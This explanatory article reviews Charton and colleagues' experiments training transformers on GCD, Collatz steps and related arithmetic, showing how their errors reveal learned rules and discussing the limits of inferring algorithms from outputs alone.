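Charton concluded that his models instead use a method he compares to a sieve. A base-2 model first sorts pairs by the powers of 2 that divide both numbers, giving the classes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. When it learns to test for divisibility by 3, it splits each class into multiples and non-multiples of 3, adding the classes 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96. The next number it learns is again a prime or a prime power.

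The errors are strong evidence that the models don't use Euclid's algorithm. The algorithm works equally well whether the GCD is 29 or 30, but the best log-uniform models got 30 right and answered 1 for 29. The evidence that they use a sieve is more limited. A sieve, such as the ancient one for finding primes, removes multiples step by step during a single calculation, whereas Charton's models learn their tests one at a time over hundreds of epochs. We can't tell from their answers whether a trained model applies these tests one after another, all at once or in some other way. The order in which models learn primes also depends on the data. The base-1000 model, for example, learned 11 before 3.

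Learning the procedure, whatever it is, does not seem to require a transformer. Charton repeated the experiments with LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a memory forward. With uniform operands, both reached 38 correct GCDs in base 420 and 2 in base 31, the same as transformers. With log-uniform operands and outcomes, the best recurrent model reached 76, compared with 91 for transformers, though it trained for only 450 epochs instead of 1,000. Charton reports how many values these networks got right but not their wrong answers, so the evidence that they follow the same rules is indirect.

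Arithmetic with fractions takes more than computing GCDs. Charton's models simplified at most 0.21% of fractions correctly, doing little better in three other bases than in base 10, and those trained to add or multiply fractions scored 0%. He attributes these failures to the difficulty of computing the GCD, but simplifying a fraction also takes two whole-number divisions, and a separate model trained on division scored at most 21% with numbers in the same range. All the fraction models trained on uniformly drawn numbers, so they also lacked the easy examples that helped so much with the GCD.

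### Repeated examples

In all these experiments, the models almost never saw the same pair twice. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, tested whether this helped learning. They went back to uniform operands in base 1000 and trained models on about one billion examples each, varying only how many were distinct.

| Distinct pairs | Average correct GCDs |
|---|---|
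| 1 million | 21 |
| 5 million | about 38 |
| 25 million | 62 |
| 50 million | 60 |
| 100 million | 37 |
| Always new | 27 |

The models trained on 25 million pairs, each used about 42 times, got more than twice as many GCDs right as those trained only on new pairs. With 5 million pairs or fewer, the models overfitted, meaning that they kept improving on their training pairs while getting worse on new ones.

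Charton and Kempe devised two-set training to get the benefits of repetition without overfitting. They picked 50,000 pairs at random, drew a quarter of the training examples from these, and the rest from a much larger supply. Over 600 million examples, each of the 50,000 pairs came up about 3,000 times. Models trained this way averaged 67 correct GCDs when the larger supply was unlimited, compared with 25 without the repeated set. With a supply of 100 million pairs, they averaged 69.

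The choice of repeated pairs made little difference. Sets with small numbers, large GCDs or only easy GCDs did no better than random ones. With a set of log-uniform operands and GCDs, models got at most 73 GCDs right, a small gain given that training entirely on such pairs yields 91. Mixing repeated and other pairs within each training batch of 64 examples did matter. When each batch contained only one kind, the models never got more than 15 GCDs right.

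Charton and Kempe asked how a transformer could treat a repeated pair differently from a new one when each repeated pair came up only once in about 200,000 examples, but they left the question open. They also scored their models by the number of correct GCDs and did not list the wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the rules describe models trained on repeated examples.

They expected repetition to help in fine-tuning language models. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it does. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 400 worked solutions, 128 times each, beat one trained on 51,200 solutions once each by 12 to 26 percentage points on mathematics and science tests, partly because models that saw each solution once often failed to finish their answers.

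In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues proposed an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives to each input token. They studied a task in which only one token in a sequence matters. The model has to learn which token to attend to and how to use it, and each is hard to learn without the other. At first, attention is spread evenly over all T tokens, so the relevant token contributes only 1/T of the signal and learning stalls.

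Repetition breaks the deadlock. If one particular token often appears in the relevant position, the model quickly learns what to do with it. This gives attention a clearer signal about where to look, and better attention then speeds up learning for all other tokens. In a simplified model, the length of the stall is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²),

where d is the number of dimensions of each token and p is the probability that the repeated token appears. With d = 64 and p = 0.2, the stall is about 44% shorter than without repetition. On a more realistic task, looking up a value that appeared earlier in the sequence, this kind of repetition made transformers learn about twice as fast. Too much of it led to overfitting, as in the GCD experiments.

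Zucchet and colleagues cite the GCD results as motivation but did not test their theory on them, and it applies only loosely. A pair in base 1000 usually has only six tokens, and a divisibility test for 3 needs all four digits, so the model has little to search for. Their mechanism also depends on some tokens being more common than others, but among 50,000 random pairs, each of the 1,000 digit symbols appears about 200 times.

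In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) suggest that small datasets help because repeating them reinforces the accidental patterns found in any small sample, an effect that does not depend on particular tokens. This makes some layers' weights grow faster relative to others, which can correct a poor starting balance between layers. Consistent with this, training first on a small set with random answers also sped up later learning, including for transformers on modular addition. Better starting weights or separate learning rates for different parts of the network shrank the advantage of small datasets and sometimes removed it.

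If the same holds for the GCD, that would explain why the choice of repeated pairs hardly mattered. But Liu and colleagues did not study the GCD, and their models could train on the small set first and the large one afterward. Charton and Kempe's models needed both kinds of pairs in the same batch, which neither theory explains.

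## 2025 to 2026: the same method on the Collatz sequence, and what it leaves unexplained

A GCD model can do well by sorting pairs into a few dozen classes and giving one answer per class. For their next experiments, Charton and Narayanan chose a function from the Collatz sequence that rules out this approach. In the sequence, an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number n by (3n + 1)/2. The experiments don't depend on the famously hard conjecture, dating from 1937, that every such sequence eventually reaches 1.

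The models had to predict what Charton and Narayanan call a long Collatz step. Start with an odd number n, apply (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halve until it is odd again. Starting from 11, this gives 11 → 17 → 26 → 13. The first loop runs twice and the second once, so the loop lengths are k = 2 and k′ = 1. In general, the answer is

κ(n) = ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′.

For 11, the formula gives (9/4 × 12 − 1)/2 = 13. It is simple once one knows k and k′, but both depend on n.

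The first 50 million odd numbers have 23.5 million different answers, or about one for every two inputs, which is far too many for one answer per class. Charton slightly exaggerates this in *Mathematical Discovery*, slides for a later talk, where he describes the problem as one where almost every input has a different answer.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each. They drew n uniformly from the odd numbers up to 10¹² and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, with base 11 at 37%. It was at least 88% in every even base except 38, but in only one odd base, 33.

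### One binary digit at a time

Accuracy rose in jumps, and the levels were the same in every base, whereas those of the GCD models had depended on the base. Models at the same level mostly got the same inputs right. The base-15 and base-17 models each reached about 81% accuracy. Of 100,000 test numbers, both were right on 80,997 and both were wrong on 16,955.

To find out which inputs these were, Charton and Narayanan grouped inputs by their last binary digits. When they used enough digits, each model got either more than 95% of a group right or less than 1%.

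The endings matter because they determine the loop lengths. The number of 1s at the end of n in binary is k. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, so k = 2. Much less obviously, the ending also determines k′. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits fix both. Numbers ending in 001 have k = k′ = 1, and those ending in 1101 have k = 1 and k′ = 2. Since the last digit of an odd number is always 1, the pair (k, k′) has probability 2^−(k+k′).

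Adding up these probabilities gives the accuracy levels. A model that uses only the last binary digit treats all odd numbers as if k = k′ = 1 and is right a quarter of the time. With two digits, it can separate numbers ending in 01 from those ending in 11, and use k = 2 for those ending in 11. Each further digit splits the groups again.

| Binary digits used | Pairs (k, k′) added | Predicted accuracy (%) | Observed accuracy (%) |
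|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 25 | 24.8 (base 3) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 37.5 | 37.3 (base 11) |
| 3 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.25 | 55.9 (base 19) |
| 4 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.875 | 71.4 (base 27) |
| 5 | (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (5, 1) | 82.8 | 82.6 (base 9) |

With j binary digits, the predicted accuracy is 1 − (2j + 1)/2^(j+1). The models only roughly follow another pattern that Charton and Narayanan describe, learning pairs in increasing order of k + k′, which is the same as order of frequency. The pairs (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) are equally common, but the models learned (3, 1) a step earlier, as the digit-by-digit account predicts.

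Even bases have an advantage because a number's last digits in an even base determine its last binary digits. In base 8, for example, the last digit determines the last three binary digits.

### Loops that are too short

The errors of the odd-base models looked strange at first. The correct answer is always odd, yet the base-27 model gave even answers to 25% of the test numbers, and these made up 88% of its errors. Random guessing would have made only half of the errors even.

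Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the right one. In about 70% of the errors in odd bases, the ratio was exactly 2, 4 or another small power of 2, so the model had done the arithmetic correctly but halved too few times. When k was 1, the base-27 model had learned k′ only up to 3, and it used k′ = 3 for anything larger. Take 53, for which k = 1 and k′ = 4:

53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5.

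The rule stops after three halvings and gives 10 instead of 5.

A second rule covers inputs whose first loop is too long for the model, which then uses the largest k it has learned and k′ = 1. The base-19 model had learned k up to 3, so for 15, which has k = 4, the rule follows 15 → 23 → 35 → 53 and then halves 53 to get 26.5. The shortened first loop always stops at an odd number, so the result is never whole and the model can only approximate it. About 90% of the base-19 model's errors on such inputs followed this pattern.

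In most even bases, the wrong answers were close to power-of-2 multiples of the right answer but rarely equal to them. Every answer in the training data ended in an odd digit, so the models almost always gave odd numbers. In base 26, most of these answers differed from the exact multiple by 1, 13 or 169. In other cases, the model made the same mistake and also left off the last digit. The rules describe more than 99% of answers when k is within the range a model has learned, and 85 to 95% when it is not.

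The errors of Charton and Narayanan's best models are evidence against their conclusion that the loops, not the arithmetic, are the hard part. The base-24 model made only 243 errors in 100,000, and 93% of these were within 3% of the right answer. In one case, the correct digits were 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 3, 20, 2, 20, 1, and the model replaced the 3 and the second 20 both with 8. A loop one step too short would have put the answer off by a factor of about 2 or 2/3, so the model seems to have had the right loop lengths in these cases and made mistakes in the arithmetic. These errors occurred mostly at large k, where the calculation involves multiplying by a high power of 3.

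### Rebalancing made things worse

Log-uniform training data had greatly improved the GCD models, so Charton and Narayanan tried making long first loops more common. They drew k from 1 to 16, either uniformly or with probability proportional to 1/k, and left the test set unchanged. No odd-base model scored above 1.3%, and accuracy in base 27 fell from 71.8% to 1.1% with uniform k. Even-base models did better. Base 24 reached 100%, although base 50 fell from 89.5% to 49.3% with uniform k.

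One possible reason is that the odd-base models lost their easy first step. Treating every number as if k = k′ = 1 gives the right answer for 25% of ordinary inputs but only 3% when k is uniformly distributed. But when the probability of each k is proportional to 1/k, it is still right for about 15%, and those models also failed.

Simplifying the task also lowered accuracy in some bases. When the models had to output only k and k′, without calculating κ(n), those using bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 were always right. But every odd-base model stayed at 25% because it always answered (1, 1), and the base-30 model reached 56%, compared with 89% on the full task. Charton and Narayanan suggest that (1, 1) is too good a guess, since at least one of the two numbers is right in 75% of cases, so there is little error for training to correct.

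### Do the rules explain the computation?

The rules describe what a model answers for each binary ending, but they don't explain how a network finds the binary ending of a number written in base 27. Charton and Narayanan say this "remains a mystery", although they also write that their observations give "a full account of the algorithms learned by the models".

They first guessed that the models convert the number to binary. To test this, they trained 108 models to convert numbers from one base to another. Only eight reached 98% accuracy, all in cases where one base was a multiple of the other. Almost all the rest scored below 0.2%.

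This may be less mysterious than it seems. Converting a number to binary means finding all its binary digits, about 40 for numbers near 10¹², but the base-27 model only has to find the last four, which give the remainder after division by 16. To compute that remainder, it can multiply each digit of the input by a fixed weight, add the results and take the remainder of the sum. This calculation uses at most two different weights if the base is one more or one less than a multiple of 8, and four in other odd bases.

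The published accuracies fit this. Of the 14 odd bases with at most two weights, 12 reached 70% or more, an accuracy that requires four binary digits. Of the 14 with four weights, only bases 21, 27, 45 and 51 did.

Those four bases are all divisible by 3, which makes multiplying by 3 easier because the carry from each digit depends on that digit alone. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that this matters for a single Collatz step, where a transformer needed about 400 different training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8. So the odd-base models may be computing weighted digit sums. But the evidence is a correlation across 28 models, and confirming this explanation would require looking inside the networks.

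A model's answers may not reveal its algorithm, even when they are all correct. A well-known example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small network to add numbers modulo 59. Both learned to place the numbers around circles. The researchers concluded that one kind adds the two numbers' angles (the "clock" algorithm), while the other finds the midpoint between the two points and checks which slice of the circle it falls in (the "pizza" algorithm).

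The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center even though their sums differ. The network compensates for this by combining several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three.

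*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later disputed that these were two algorithms, describing clock and pizza as versions of a single, more abstract one. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers then examined models that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the pizza's disc-shaped pattern in the supposed clock network too. They argue that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm, and that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

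The objection to Charton's method holds whether the networks learned one algorithm or two, because correct sums alone could not have shown which. But studying the networks' internals did not settle the question quickly either. Some of the original evidence also came from the networks' outputs, in the scores they gave the correct answer. The pizza network's score depended on how far apart the two inputs were, while the clock network's did not. Charton's experiments use only the final answer, not these scores.

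Charton and Narayanan defend their approach by pointing to how much the rules predict, including wrong answers, and to how they found the rules. They used known mathematics to decide what to look for, and they could check each guess on new inputs. The work also led them to their theorem on binary endings, though Charton notes that the theorem is related to one by Kontorovich and Sinai from 2006.

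The modular exponentiation study tried both approaches on a model much like Charton's. To look inside the model, Africa and colleagues replaced the activations of individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, with activations from a different input. For ordinary powers, where no remainder needs to be taken, the heads in the last layer were enough to match the full model's accuracy. This locates part of the computation but doesn't explain how it works. The model could also have memorized these powers, because the modulus was at most 100 and, leaving out powers of 0 and 1, only 15 combinations of a base and an exponent of at least 2 give a result below 100.

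Africa and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of numbers and colored them by properties such as parity and smallest prime factor, but found no clear clusters. The outputs gave the clearest sign of structure. Accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 jumped from 20% to 100% at the same time, which suggests that the model had learned something these multiples of 23 share.

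Their outputs also suggested a false rule. At one stage, the model answered 19 in all 10,012 test cases where the right answer was 91, but these contained only 512 different problems. In a larger sample without repeats, the most common wrong answer was 1, so a rule inferred from outputs may depend on which inputs were tested.

### Small models and language models

A second objection is that these are small models trained on one task with correct answers. Charton and Narayanan say their models "never hallucinate random solutions", and the near-correct matrix answers of 2022 suggested the same. General language models still often make things up. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

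These figures measure something different from what Charton means by hallucination. Artificial Analysis penalizes a wrong answer but not a refusal to answer. Charton's models can't refuse, so by that standard their hallucination rate would be 100%. He claims that their wrong answers are sensibly related to the right ones. That is easy to check when the answer is a number or a matrix, but much harder when the question is, say, who wrote a book.

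Charton has become more cautious about the reason for the difference. In *Transformers for Mathematical Discovery*, his slides for a November 2025 workshop, he called the absence of hallucination a consequence of supervised learning, meaning training on problems paired with correct answers. In later slides he asked instead, "Because of supervision?" The paper argues that language models learn what is plausible, which is often a poor guide to what is true, while his models see only true examples. None of the experiments compares the two kinds of training on the same problem, so they can't show whether supervision is the cause.

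The method would also be hard to apply to language models. It relies on knowing the exact right answer and controlling the training data, and researchers rarely have both for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Charton and Narayanan hope their approach will help explain language models, but they did not try it on one.

### Charton's recent views

Charton asks whether well-understood math problems could become "the new toolbox for AI interpretability research". He also connects his results to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. He argues that when a model's wrong answers are close to the right ones and follow rules, the model has learned more about the problem than its output shows, a point also made in the paper's title, *Transformers know more than they can tell*.

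The Collatz errors also fit a simpler description. A model that answers 10 instead of 5 has learned some special cases of a formula and applies one where it doesn't hold. It lacks the correct loop length, and nothing in its answer shows otherwise. Charton suggests probing the models' internal representations for such hidden knowledge, which would go beyond the outputs he has studied so far.

Charton began applying machine learning to mathematical problems in 2019, when it was still a niche area, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In June 2026, the French newspaper Le Figaro interviewed him and the mathematician Amaury Hayat about the future of mathematics with AI. The headline begins with an unattributed quotation, "No one had imagined that it would go so fast," according to *Amaury Hayat and François Charton were interviewed in Le Figaro* (2026),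 a notice from CERMICS, their laboratory at the École des Ponts.
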